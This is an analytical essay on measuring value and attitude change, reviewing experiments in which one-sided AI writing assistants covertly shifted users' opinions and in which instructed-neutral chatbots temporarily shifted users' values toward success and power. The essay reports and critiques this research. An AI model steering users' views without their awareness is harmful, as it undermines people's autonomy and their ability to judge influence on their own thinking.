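Even researchers who rely on latent variables sometimes argue as Welzel does. The PVQ-RR's humility items had acceptable reliability in only 4 of the 49 groups. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that any index of humility may be unreliable because similar items cannot capture both sides of the concept, but that such an index may still predict attitudes and behaviour.

The arithmetic argument is much less useful for studying chatbots. It depends on large differences between averages, and a month of chatbot use is unlikely to move a group from the middle of a scale to its end. If treated and control groups have similar averages and the test still fails, the ends of the scale are probably not the reason. Good predictions across countries also provide little reassurance, since they may come from differences unrelated to how one person changes.

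### Three views of what lies beneath an answer

Welzel and his critics disagree about what a value is, as well as about statistics. The critics treat a value as something in people that causes their answers, whereas Welzel treats it as a composite defined by its parts. On an older view, many answers express nothing that existed before the question was asked. Whether an AI changed only the answers depends on which of these views is right.

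Suppose a man talks with a chatbot for weeks about a friend's marriage. Afterward, his rating of how justifiable divorce is has risen from 3 to 9 on a 1-to-10 scale, while his other eleven answers to the emancipative values questions stay the same. Converted to a 0-to-1 scale, his divorce score rises from 0.22 to 0.89, which raises his index by a twelfth of that increase, or about 0.06.

The measurement model, answer = τ + λθ + error, treats the broader value, θ, as a latent cause of the answers. If the man had become more emancipative, θ would have risen, and his other answers should have tended to rise with it. Since they did not, the chatbot probably changed his opinion of divorce without changing the broader value. In this model, "the AI changed only the answers" means that θ stayed the same and something else in the sum changed. Invariance tests are useful because a common cause should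 produce a recognizable pattern across the items.

Some survey items may correlate partly because they are worded alike, so correlation does not prove a common cause. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn the wording of the PVQ-RR items into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Similarities between these lists, calculated without any respondents' ratings, explained 55% of the variation in how closely the 19 values are related in human data. This does not show that values are only words, because the models learned from text written by people who have values.

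Emancipative values can be treated as a **composite**, like the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. If a country's schools improve, its human development rises by definition, even if incomes stay the same. On this view, the man's emancipative values did rise by 0.06. His answers can change without his values changing only if the answers misreport the parts, for instance because he misread the question or gave the chatbot's opinion of divorce while keeping his own. Researchers would have to check his answer about divorce directly. As Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues explain, the parts of a composite need not correlate, so the usual tests are of little use.

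The size of the change also depends on how the researchers built the index. If they had given all the weight to the three questions on divorce, abortion and homosexuality, the same man's score would have moved by 0.22. This is why the critics want a theoretical argument for a composite index before anyone uses it.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse examined interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues their answers changed so erratically that he concluded many of them had no real opinion and answered almost at random. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could make stable opinions look unstable. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed that most people have many partly conflicting considerations about an issue and construct an answer on the spot by averaging those that come to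 mind.

Suppose Ines has ten considerations about success. Six would lead her to tick 6 and four would lead her to tick 2, so the average of all ten is 4.4. On an ordinary day she thinks of three favourable ones and two unfavourable ones, which also average 4.4, and she ticks 4. After an hour on her business plan with the chatbot, she thinks of four favourable ones and one unfavourable one, which average 5.2, and she ticks 5. The chatbot has changed her answer by changing which considerations came to mind, but she still has the same ten. If it had instead given her five lasting new reasons to want success, the average of all fifteen would be 4.9, and we could fairly say that her values had changed.

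In Converse's more radical version, someone without an opinion has no value that the AI could have left unchanged. That may be true for obscure policy questions, but it fits broad values poorly. Schwartz's students' scores for achievement as a value correlated at over .8 across several weeks, which would not happen if they had answered at random.

If survey answers depend on what comes to mind, even a later measurement may not show whether daily chatbot users have changed, because the chatbot can keep the same considerations in their minds for as long as they use it. Researchers could ask a random half of the users to stop for a few weeks before the last questionnaire. If the shift in answers disappears only in that half, it depended on continued use.

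## A writing assistant that favoured one side

Zaller and Feldman proposed that people put together their survey answers from whatever comes to mind. If so, software that supplies arguments while people write should be able to change those answers. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments that tested this with 2,582 participants. The software was an autocomplete, which suggests the next words as someone types, and the researchers set it up to favour one side of a public debate.

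Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran a similar experiment with 1,506 people who wrote about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that favoured social media moved their later survey answers 0.22 standard deviations towards its side, and one that criticized social media moved them 0.19 the other way.

### The two experiments

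Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes the design of the newer experiments.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Essay topic | Standardized testing in education | One of four, assigned at random: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
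| Language model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Comparison groups | One group wrote without help; another read the AI's arguments as a fixed list and then wrote without the autocomplete | One group wrote without help |
| Attitude questions | After writing | Weeks before writing and again after it |
| Warnings about bias | None | Some participants got one before writing, others right after it |

In the first experiment, the assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words as participants typed, and participants could press tab to accept one. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example from the second experiment. A participant began a sentence with "In my view", and the software continued it with "the death penalty should be illegal in America", citing the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants then answered the question "Should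 the death penalty be illegal?" on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 meaning "not sure".

Participants who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. The fixed list had a weaker effect than the autocomplete. In the first experiment, about 30% of participants with the autocomplete accepted none of its words, and their answers shifted too. In the second, the answers of people who used the assistant shifted from those they had given weeks earlier, while the control group's did not.

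An average shift of half a point could mean that half the participants moved one point, or that one in eight went all the way from no to yes. Since 3 means "not sure", someone who moved from 3 to 4 may have become more certain without coming to see the issue differently.

All this happened within one sitting. The participants may have changed their attitudes, but they may also have answered as they did because they wanted to be consistent with the essay they had just written, because the assistant's arguments were fresh in their minds, or because they had guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

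### Influence that participants did not notice

About three quarters of those who wrote with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and Dolan reports that most of them completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or their arguments. Jakesch and colleagues had found much the same. In their study, 10% of participants noticed that the assistant was unbalanced when it took their side, compared with 30% when it took the opposite side. Only about a third of those it agreed with and a fifth of those it disagreed with thought it had inspired or changed their argument.

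These figures probably exaggerate how little people noticed. A suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced, so it is unclear whether people who agreed with "reasonable and balanced" thought the suggestions were balanced. Participants also answered after the assistant had influenced them, and people tend to find the case for a view fair once they have accepted it. But even allowing for these problems, many people were influenced without knowing it, so a user saying that an AI hasn't influenced her is poor evidence that it hasn't.

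Asking users about their earlier opinions would not solve the problem. In the 2023 experiment, the researchers did not want participants to commit to an opinion before writing, so they used a retrospective pretest, asking at the end what participants had thought of social media before taking part. Random assignment had made the groups' earlier opinions equal on average, yet the assistant shifted participants' recollections of them by 14% of a standard deviation. If the recollections moved in the same direction as present opinions, which seems likely, subtracting them from present opinions would leave only about a third of the true effect. An analyst using the retrospective formulas would misclassify the rest, which was persuasion, as recalibration.

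Bhat, who worked on both projects, later studied how people experience writing with a one-sided assistant. In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), 19 participants used one to write about social media, then watched a replay of their session while an interviewer asked what they had been thinking. They described reading each suggestion and keeping it if they agreed with it. They felt in control because they could always delete the text. One said, "I can see that I have deviated from my original neutral stance", and was fine with it.

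This may be why the warnings failed. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, "We told people before, and after, to be careful", but attitudes shifted just as much. A person who checks every suggestion against her own opinion may feel that she is already being careful. Warnings can work in other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT was less persuasive to participants who were told before the conversation that its training data leaned towards the other party. That warning gave people a political reason to distrust the AI, and the AI was openly arguing with them, so they had an explicit argument to resist.

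### Demand effects

A demand effect occurs when participants work out what the researchers expect and change their answers to match. The psychologist Martin Orne described the problem in 1962, when experimenters usually met participants in a laboratory and their manner could give hints. Participants may want to help science, please the researcher or, on paid platforms, make sure they get paid. A demand effect differs from social desirability, where participants give answers that sound respectable, whether or not the researchers expect them.

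In a randomized experiment, demand does damage only if it differs between the groups:

observed effect = true effect + (demand in the treatment group − demand in the control group)

If everyone who writes about testing suspects that the researchers like testing, both groups' answers rise and the difference between them stays the same. The worry is that only the assisted group had a hint about which answer to give, because only that group saw one-sided suggestions.

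Researchers can't observe demand directly, but they can create it on purpose and measure how much it changes behaviour. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, told some participants that the researchers expected them to do more of something than they normally would, and told others that the researchers expected them to do less. If people tend to go along with such statements, and the statements are stronger than any hints in the study itself, the behaviour of an uninfluenced participant must lie between that of the two groups.

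To bound a treatment effect, researchers do this in both the treatment and the control group. Here are invented averages for a repeat of the testing experiment, on the five-point scale:

| | Told that the researchers expect less support | Told that the researchers expect more support |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote alone | 2.90 | 3.10 |
| Wrote with the assistant | 3.35 | 3.55 |

The smallest effect compatible with these numbers is the difference between the lowest assisted group and the highest unassisted one, 3.35 − 3.10 = 0.25. The largest is 3.55 − 2.90 = 0.65. Since even the smallest is above zero, demand could have inflated the effect but not produced all of it.

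De Quidt and his co-authors tried this on 11 standard economics tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, with about 19,000 online participants. The gap between the two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations, ranging from almost nothing in an unpaid effort task to 0.29 when people decided how much money to return to someone who had trusted them. When the researchers instead told participants "You will do us a favor" by doing more or less than usual, the average gap grew to 0.6. People can evidently respond to a researcher's wishes if these are stated strongly enough.

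If answers to the testing question have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the milder statements would open a gap of about 0.16 points within each group. Subtracting this from the shift of 0.45 leaves a lower bound of 0.29, which is still above zero. The request for a favour would open a gap of about 0.72 points, which would push the lower bound below zero. The milder figure is more relevant because the accounts of the experiments don't suggest that anyone asked participants for a favour. But people lose no money by misreporting an opinion, whereas some of the economic tasks involved real money, so the gap for opinion questions could be larger than 0.13 standard deviations.

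Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested studies closer to this one. They repeated five well-known experiments from political science in five online surveys with more than 12,000 respondents. In one, people read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and an article that stressed free speech was supposed to make them more willing to allow it. At random, some respondents also learned what the researchers expected. Mummolo and Peterson then calculated

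(effect among informed respondents) − (effect among uninformed respondents)

which should be positive if respondents try to help. It was not distinguishable from zero in most of the comparisons. The one borderline result went the wrong way, with informed respondents slightly less inclined to confirm the hypothesis, and it did not recur when the researchers repeated that experiment. Some respondents were even offered 25 cents to answer as the researchers expected. This sometimes changed the results, but on average across the experiments it made no detectable difference.

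Part of the reason is that many respondents were not paying attention. Without help, 33% picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven, and some of them must have been guessing. Stating the hypothesis outright raised that share by only 10 to 22 percentage points in the first two surveys. Demand effects may therefore be larger among people who pay attention.

More recent work has reached similar conclusions. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports results from 2,254 participants, including an experiment designed to change attitudes towards a group. Participants who learned the hypothesis believed it was the one being tested, but did not answer differently. In a review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that the potential impact of these effects is limited and that good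 study design is normally enough to deal with them.

In the writing experiments, the fixed list is the best evidence against a demand effect. Participants could guess what the researchers expected from a page of arguments that all support testing at least as easily as from suggestions that appear one at a time. Those who wanted to please the researchers should therefore have shifted at least as much after reading the list, but participants shifted less. The survey also included unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

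The share of people who guess a study's purpose also limits how much of the shift such guessing could explain. In the 2023 experiment, about 14% mentioned that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. If a similar share had guessed in the newer experiments and only they had moved, each would have had to move more than three points on a five-point scale to produce an average shift of nearly half a point. Even if a third had guessed, each would have had to move almost a point and a half.

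The warnings leave a small possibility of demand effects. A participant who learns that the assistant is biased can more easily work out that the study is about influence. She may then try to show that she was influenced or that she resisted. If the warnings made some people more resistant and others more obliging, the two effects could have cancelled out. Repeating the experiment with the two opposite statements of expectation would settle the matter cheaply.

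### Consistency with the essay

A participant who has just written that schools need standardized tests may be reluctant to oppose them in a survey. Williams-Ceci, as quoted by Dolan, gives two possible explanations. One is cognitive dissonance, in which people adjust the attitude they report to match what they wrote. The other is self-perception, in which people without a firm opinion may infer one from their own behaviour, much as someone who notices she has eaten three helpings concludes she must have been hungry.

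Someone who ticks 4 to avoid contradicting her essay has changed only her answer, whereas someone who reads her essay and concludes that she supports testing now does support it, at least until something else persuades her otherwise.

People who had the AI's arguments inserted into their own sentences moved further than people who saw them in a fixed list, which supports consistency as an explanation. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from leading people to put one-sided views into their own writing.

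The participants who accepted none of the suggestions are evidence against this explanation, since their essays contained no AI text for them to agree with. They are not a random group, so comparing them with the whole control group could mislead. However, the comparison probably underestimates the assistant's effect. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none had probably started further from its position than the average control participant. If they still ended up closer to it, they must have moved at least as far as the difference between the groups.

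But people can adopt a suggested idea without accepting the suggested words. Bhat and colleagues sorted the suggestions and essays from 1,291 sessions of the 2023 experiment, including control sessions, into 20 topics such as mental health. Participants who saw suggestions on a topic were much more likely to write about it, even when the researchers excluded text accepted directly from the suggestions. Some of this link arises because autocomplete continues what the writer has begun, so a writer who mentions anxiety will get suggestions about anxiety. Still, it is plausible that people who refused every suggestion wrote some of the same arguments in their own words, and then wanted to be consistent with them.

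Two other results make it less likely that the shift came purely from people staying consistent with their essays. In the 2023 study, the assistants moved the opinions in participants' essays by about half a standard deviation but their survey answers by only about a fifth, so people did not simply carry the essay's position over into the survey. In the newer study, the shift stayed the same when participants were told right after writing that the assistant was biased, even though anyone who had inferred their opinion from their essay could then have blamed the essay on the software. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who feel in control of what they write may see no reason to blame the software.

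Researchers could reduce the pressure to appear consistent by presenting the attitude survey as a separate study by another team. To test self-perception, they could ask some participants to copy out a one-sided text that they know someone else wrote. These participants would spend as long on the same arguments as the others, but would have much less reason to conclude that the opinions were their own.

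### Fresh arguments or a changed attitude

One writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed had planned to focus on the positive sides of social media. The assistant kept suggesting critical sentences about fake news, mental health and harassment, and the writer accepted them because "they weren't wrong". The assistant only determined which of the writer's existing beliefs went into the essay, without teaching the writer anything new, and those same beliefs would be the first to come to mind in a survey a few minutes later. Williams-Ceci also mentions this third mechanism and calls it biased scanning.

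The fixed list was meant to control for exposure to the arguments themselves. People who read the list had the same arguments available but shifted less, so information alone cannot account for the whole effect. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, the study's 2024 preprint, already drew this conclusion. But participants read the list only once, before they started writing, and could skim it. The autocomplete suggestions kept appearing in the middle of participants' own sentences, where the people in Bhat's interviews found them hard to ignore. The arguments were therefore probably fresher in the minds of the autocomplete users when they took the survey, and the list does not rule this out as a reason for their larger shift.

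A change in attitude also fits the results. Individual participants' answers had shifted since they were first asked, weeks before the second experiment, and the control group shows that writing an essay was not enough to cause the shift. In the 2023 study, participants' essays leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, and the lean did not grow as they went on. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which good arguments gradually win people over. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that the influence was at least partly subconscious.

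To find out whether the change lasts, researchers have to ask the question again later, as another team did two weeks after conversations about moral judgements. Dolan notes that the writing experiments measured only short-term effects, and the researchers themselves thought the shift in 2023 was likely to be temporary. To keep participants from repeating their first answers, researchers could ask a random half of them only at the follow-up.

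### One question per topic

These explanations all concern what happened in the participants' minds, but the measure adds a separate problem. As in the randomized trials, an assistant may change the attitude, the answer to one particular question, or both, and researchers cannot tell which from a single question. They can therefore learn almost nothing about DIF from one question per topic, however many people answer it.

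An item-specific effect is a real possibility here because the example suggestion contained almost the same words as the survey question. A participant who has just read that the death penalty "should be illegal" may agree with that statement and still support the execution of a particular murderer.

Having several topics helps a little, because an oddity in the wording of the testing question could not explain a shift on fracking. In the 2023 experiment, assistants favouring opposite sides moved answers in opposite directions, so a general habit of saying yes cannot explain its results. But if the suggestions echoed the survey question on every topic, the same kind of bias could affect all of them.

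The 2023 survey had a main question and four others on the same topic. The other four covered how social media affects relationships with friends and family, whether it leads to mental health problems or addiction, whether it spreads false information and hate, and whether the government should regulate social media companies. Five questions are enough to check whether the assistant moved the answers in proportion to each question's loading, and the data are public.

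The result would be hard to interpret, though. Someone may believe that social media is good for society but harms teenagers' mental health, and views on regulation depend partly on what a person thinks of government. If the answers moved out of proportion, the assistant may have had item-specific effects, or the five questions may never have measured a single attitude. An invariance test within the control group, for example between younger and older participants, would give some idea of how well the questions measure a single attitude without any AI.

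A new experiment on the death penalty could add questions that avoid the words used in the assistant's suggestions. For example, participants could be asked whether life imprisonment is enough punishment for the worst murders, and whether a governor should pardon a prisoner on death row. If their answers shifted along with their answers about making the penalty illegal, they would have done more than pick up a phrase. Even then, they might have changed their minds about the Constitution without caring any more or less about mercy and retribution. Researchers would have to measure those values with questions that don't mention the death penalty.

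## A chatbot thinking partner and a shift that faded

The writing assistants were designed to favour one side, and the main result for each topic came from a single question. Rahman and colleagues instead told three commercial chatbots not to recommend anything, and measured people's values with the PVQ-RR, Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. The answers still shifted towards personal values and away from social ones.

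### Three dilemmas in half an hour

The participants in this preregistered experiment were 200 US adults from Prolific, a platform for recruiting paid volunteers. Three times in a session of about half an hour, each participant read a post by someone who wanted advice, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and rated 19 portraits.

The posts came from Reddit, and each set the writer's interests against obligations to other people. One man has been offered a better-paid, more senior job in another city, but his partner likes the city where they live. An 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, while his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. A 23-year-old who pays half the household's rent and cares for a sibling with a learning disability has signed a lease two hours away.

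The four groups of 50 differed only in the second round. Before writing their advice, participants in three of the groups talked with a chatbot (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash). Its instructions were to act as a "thinking partner" and help the participant reason without recommending an action, advocating any values or settling the dilemma. These participants all opened with the same prewritten message, which asked what was worth weighing, and then typed freely. They could move on after five messages or ten minutes.

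The control group read a fixed text of about 350 words under the same "thinking partner" label. An AI had written the text from summaries by the three chatbots, restating only considerations already in the post. The comparison therefore shows what a conversation adds to reading AI text, which includes the exchange itself, possibly new considerations, and more time. The second round took the chatbot groups 12 to 14 minutes and the control group 9. Since no group went without AI, the study cannot show whether the fixed text itself had an effect.

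### A rise in Self-Enhancement

Of the four sets of values on Schwartz's circle, Openness to Change and Self-Enhancement have a personal focus, while Conservation and Self-Transcendence have a social one. The main outcome was the difference between the two sides:

personal focus = average of the 7 personal items − average of the 10 social items

(The other two items, on humility and on saving face, belong to neither side.) Rahman and colleagues calculated this from centred ratings, but centring doesn't change the result because it lowers both sides by the same amount.

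All four groups started slightly on the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. Just after the conversation, the score had risen 0.43 points more in the ChatGPT group than in the control group, 0.38 more in the Claude group and 0.31 more in the Gemini group. These effects equal 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations of the first scores. The differences between the chatbots could easily be due to chance.

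Most of this shift came from Self-Enhancement, the pursuit of success and power, whose centred score rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group. Each questionnaire had only three Self-Enhancement items. If only these three items had changed, they would have had to rise by about 0.67 to produce a centred rise of 0.56, because they also raise the average that centring subtracts. The average of the seven personal items would then rise by 3/7 × 0.67 = 0.29, which is two thirds to nine tenths of the shift, depending on the group.

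Centred Self-Transcendence, which measures concern for others relative to other values, fell mainly because ratings of the other values rose. Rahman and colleagues note that the raw score barely changed, with changes between −0.01 and −0.20, while participants' average rating across all the items rose by 0.07 to 0.26. A headline could easily misreport this as chatbots making people care less about others.

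The researchers also describe each group's change as a direction on Schwartz's circle, with Openness to Change at 0°, Self-Enhancement at 270° and personal focus halfway between them at 315°. The chatbot groups moved towards 290° to 300°, which the researchers interpret as the whole set of values turning together towards personal focus. But the control group also moved about a third as far, towards 17°. Subtracting its movement from that of the chatbot groups leaves directions of about 267° to 279°, almost straight towards Self-Enhancement. The conversation seems to have raised the importance of success and power in particular, since the control group also moved towards Openness to Change without it.

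### How much of it faded

At the third questionnaire, the chatbot groups' scores differed from the control group's by between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none of the differences was significant. The chatbot groups' scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points since the second questionnaire.

The chatbot groups ended about 0.2 to 0.3 points above their own starting points, level with the control group, whose score had also risen. The control group's score rose by roughly 0.1 points from the first questionnaire to the second, judging by the changes in its average profile, and by another 0.11 from the second to the third. Three dilemmas in a row about whether people may put themselves first might be enough to cause this drift. Without a control group, the researchers would have seen a rise of about half a point and concluded that roughly half of it had lasted.

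The reported p-values imply a margin of error of about 0.26 points on each of these comparisons. The evidence that the shift shrank is therefore fairly good, but the comparisons could have missed a remaining effect of a quarter of a point.

Another difference became clear only at the third questionnaire. Participants' value profiles (their four centred scores taken together) had become 8% to 22% less spread out in the chatbot groups and about 12% more spread out in the control group. The contrast was significant for ChatGPT and Gemini but not quite for Claude. Participants in the chatbot groups had become more alike in how sharply they distinguished between values. For example, someone with centred scores of +1 and −1 on two values ranks them in the same order as someone with +0.5 and −0.5, but distinguishes between them twice as sharply. Rahman and colleagues found no convergence on which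 values participants put first at the third questionnaire, and at the second the chatbot groups had if anything grown more diverse in this respect.

How sharply people distinguish between values is hard to separate from how they use the answer scale. Twelve of the 200 participants had a completely flat profile in at least one round, almost certainly because they ticked the same box throughout. Flat profiles cannot explain the main shift, because they give a personal focus score of exactly 0 and the chatbot groups' averages rose past 0. But if people used fewer of the answer boxes, their profiles could narrow as they did in the third round, even if their values had not changed.

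### Three forms instead of one questionnaire repeated

People who rate the same portraits three times in half an hour will remember some of their answers and repeat them. Rahman and colleagues avoided this with **parallel forms**, which are sets of different items designed to measure the same thing equally well. They split the 57 portraits of the PVQ-RR into three forms of 19, with one portrait in each form for every one of Schwartz's 19 narrower values. Nobody saw the same portrait twice.

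To check the forms, they had 100 other people fill in all 57 items. Scores from different forms correlated at .79 on average. Some forms were slightly easier to agree with than others, and average scores for Openness to Change and Self-Enhancement differed by up to 0.37 points, which is about as large as the chatbots' effect. If everyone had filled in form A before the conversation and form B after it, the difference between the forms could have been mistaken for an effect of the AI.

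The researchers counted the forms as equivalent because the differences stayed within half a point, but that margin is wider than the effect they were looking for. Rotating the forms protects the result because about a third of each group received each form in every round, so the differences between forms cancel out when one group is compared with another.

The check on the 100 volunteers compared form A with form B in the same people, and it shows that the forms are similar for people who have not just talked to a chatbot. It does not show whether form A works the same way for someone who has just had a conversation about salaries. Finding out would take a test of invariance or DIF between the chatbot groups and the control group. Neither the paper nor its two appendices reports such a test or any results for single items. The main statistical model allows for differences in difficulty between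 the forms, but it assumes that the conversation had the same effect on all three.

Parallel forms also ruled out Oort's procedure for finding response shift, which tracks the same items across occasions, because no participant answered any item twice. Repeating a few items on every form would have made this check possible, with slightly less protection against participants remembering their earlier answers.

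### Values that a situation activates

Rahman and colleagues think the conversation briefly activated certain values. In their view, a value affects a judgement only when something in the situation brings it to mind. Talking about whether to take a promotion brings success and status to mind, and the effect weakens as the person moves on to something else.

*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes value traits, which are what is important to a person in general, from value states, which are what is important to them at one moment in one context. A woman who values benevolence highly responds more readily than others when someone needs help, though she does not act benevolently all day.

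Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, reviewed 25 experiments that tried to change people's values. They explain temporary change through links in memory. A song or a picture can remind a person of a value she does not usually find important, and if researchers ask her about it then, she will probably rate it higher than she otherwise would. Lasting change is more likely when such events are gradual and repeated.

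One experiment in the review suggests that the chatbot result is ordinary. People who belonged to both Chinese and Western culture looked at ten pictures representing one of the two. The Western pictures raised their ratings of personal values by 0.40 standard deviations, and the Chinese pictures raised their ratings of social values by 0.43. If ten pictures can do this, ten minutes of conversation about a career and a partner should be able to as well, even without any attempt to persuade.

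It is less clear how long such effects last, because only two of the 25 experiments followed up weeks or months after the task. In one of them, the 30-minute exercise mentioned earlier, people still cared more about others after four weeks (an effect of 0.43, compared with 0.53 in a related experiment that measured it without the delay). But those participants had read evidence in favour of kindness, recalled their own kind acts and written an essay to persuade others, which is much more than anyone had to do with a neutral chatbot.

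Even if the activation account is right, it leaves open whether the participants' values changed. Skimina and colleagues use the PVQ-RR to measure traits, since respondents compare themselves with a person who finds something important in general. If a participant ticks a higher box because success happens to be on her mind, a researcher who cares about lasting values should conclude that her answer changed but her values did not. Rahman and colleagues explicitly mean the values active during a particular judgement, and in that sense the values did change. Their claim still matters in practice, because people often consult a chatbot just before making a decision.

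Researchers can measure states directly. Skimina and colleagues contacted 374 people seven times a day for a week, asked what they had been doing during the past 15 minutes, and had them rate how important each of nine values had been to them during that activity. A chatbot experiment could ask how important values were to participants both during the task and in general. If participants said that success had mattered more to them while they were writing their advice, but rated it no higher in general, that would be much better evidence of activation than a shift in PVQ-RR scores.

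### Why success and power

The researchers attribute the direction of the shift to the chatbots' own values. Studies have repeatedly found that the output of commercial models resembles the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, where people put relatively more weight on personal interests.

Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, had four models from 2023 fill in the PVQ-RR ten times each. Compared with Schwartz and Cieciuch's respondents from 49 cultural groups, all four put more weight on universalism and self-direction and less on achievement and power. As far as it goes, this result predicts a shift in a different direction from a rise in Self-Enhancement, but the models are long out of date and were told to describe the personality their creators had intended.

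More recent models come somewhat closer when choosing between two options in real dilemmas. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three consistently preferred options that stood for exploration and growth over those that stood for benevolence and connection. This preference favors the personal over the social, but growth is closer to Openness to Change than to success and power, and Chen and colleagues treat achievement as a separate category.

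A simpler explanation is the subject matter of the dilemmas, which are about pay, seniority, a scholarship, a family's reputation and rent. The control group read a text that covered these points once, whereas the chatbot groups discussed them for several minutes. The researchers kept the conversations, so they could count how often each chatbot message touched on money or status and how often on loyalty or care. If participants whose conversations dwelt on money shifted most, the topic would be a likelier cause than the chatbots' values.

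### The same items read differently

A conversation about money could also change what the items mean to people. Each form had three Self-Enhancement items, one each for achievement, power over people (dominance) and power through resources. Skimina and colleagues illustrate power through resources with buying luxury clothing brands so that other people will notice. Someone who has just spent ten minutes discussing whether a household can pay its rent may read a portrait of a person who wants money and think of family security. He would then tick a higher box than before, even though he cares no more about luxury than he did.

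Dominance is harder to reinterpret in this way. A power item from the shorter 21-item questionnaire, quoted in *Beyond stone and timber*, describes people who want "to be in charge and tell others what to do", and a discussion of rent would not lead anyone to read that more favourably. The two explanations therefore predict different patterns. In the invented figures below, the average rise across the items is the same under both explanations.

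| Items | Rise if Self-Enhancement was activated | Rise if people read the items about money differently |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Dominance | 0.6 | 0 |
| Resources | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The published averages rule out the most extreme version of the second explanation, in which a single reinterpreted item produced the whole rise in Self-Enhancement. Because the forms rotated, that result rests on nine different items. One item would have had to rise by six points to raise their average by 0.67, and the largest possible rise on the scale is five. If only the three resources items had changed, each would have had to rise by two points on average, which is possible but a large change for ten minutes. More probably, ratings rose on several kinds of item.

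A result like the right-hand column would also be inconclusive, because achievement, dominance and resources are three separate values in Schwartz's refined theory, and the conversation might have activated the wish for resources but not the wish for dominance. The rotation would help a little here too. If people really cared more about resources for a while, ratings of the resources items should rise by similar amounts on all three forms, whereas if they were reinterpreting the words, the rise should depend on how easily each portrait can be read as about security. The most direct method would be to ask some participants what they had in mind when they rated the item.

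After spending ten minutes on someone else's agonizing over a promotion, a participant may also feel rather ambitious by comparison and tick a higher box on every Self-Enhancement item. Comparing items cannot detect a change of standard that moves every item in proportion to its loading.

The timing does not help us choose between the explanations. Activated values should fade as people turn to a new dilemma, but so should a way of reading the items, or a standard for answering them, that people took from the previous dilemma. Rahman and colleagues argue that the measurement setting cannot have produced the shift, because the control group went through the same sequence of dilemma, advice and questionnaire. That is a good reason to doubt that filling in the questionnaire three times changed the answers, but the conversation could still have changed how people read the items.

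### What 50 people per condition can show

Suppose that answers to a single item have a standard deviation of 1.3 points. In the second round, about 17 people in each group filled in any given form, so a comparison for one item sets about 50 chatbot users against 17 controls. The standard error of the difference is

1.3 × √(1/50 + 1/17) = 0.37

To have an 80% chance of being detected, an effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which works out to a full point here. A rise of 0.7 points on a single item would often be missed, and a difference in how much two items rose is even harder to detect.

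The usual advice also calls for more respondents. *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* suggests at least 200 per group for tests based on logistic regression, though it says 100 can be enough for some kinds of item. Ebrahimi, Bagheri and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Machine Learning Approach to Assess Differential Item Functioning in Psychometric Questionnaires* that the standard regression can be substantially biased in small samples. They tested a version that shrinks uncertain estimates towards zero. It might make a DIF test of these data less erratic, but there would still be too few respondents.

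Rahman and colleagues could run a coarser test on the answers they already have. Combining the three forms would give them 150 chatbot users and 50 controls for each kind of item, lowering the smallest effect they could reliably detect to about 0.6 points. That is enough to distinguish the two columns of the table, but not a rise of 0.5 from one of 0.8. To detect a difference of 0.4 points on a single item, a new study with three rotating forms would need about 166 people per form in each group, or roughly 500 chatbot users and 500 controls.

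Until someone runs such a test, activation is the more plausible explanation. Pictures alone have produced shifts of the same size, three different chatbots had similar effects, and answers to more than one or two items must have changed. But the study did not test activation against the possibility that people read the items differently or judged themselves by a different standard.

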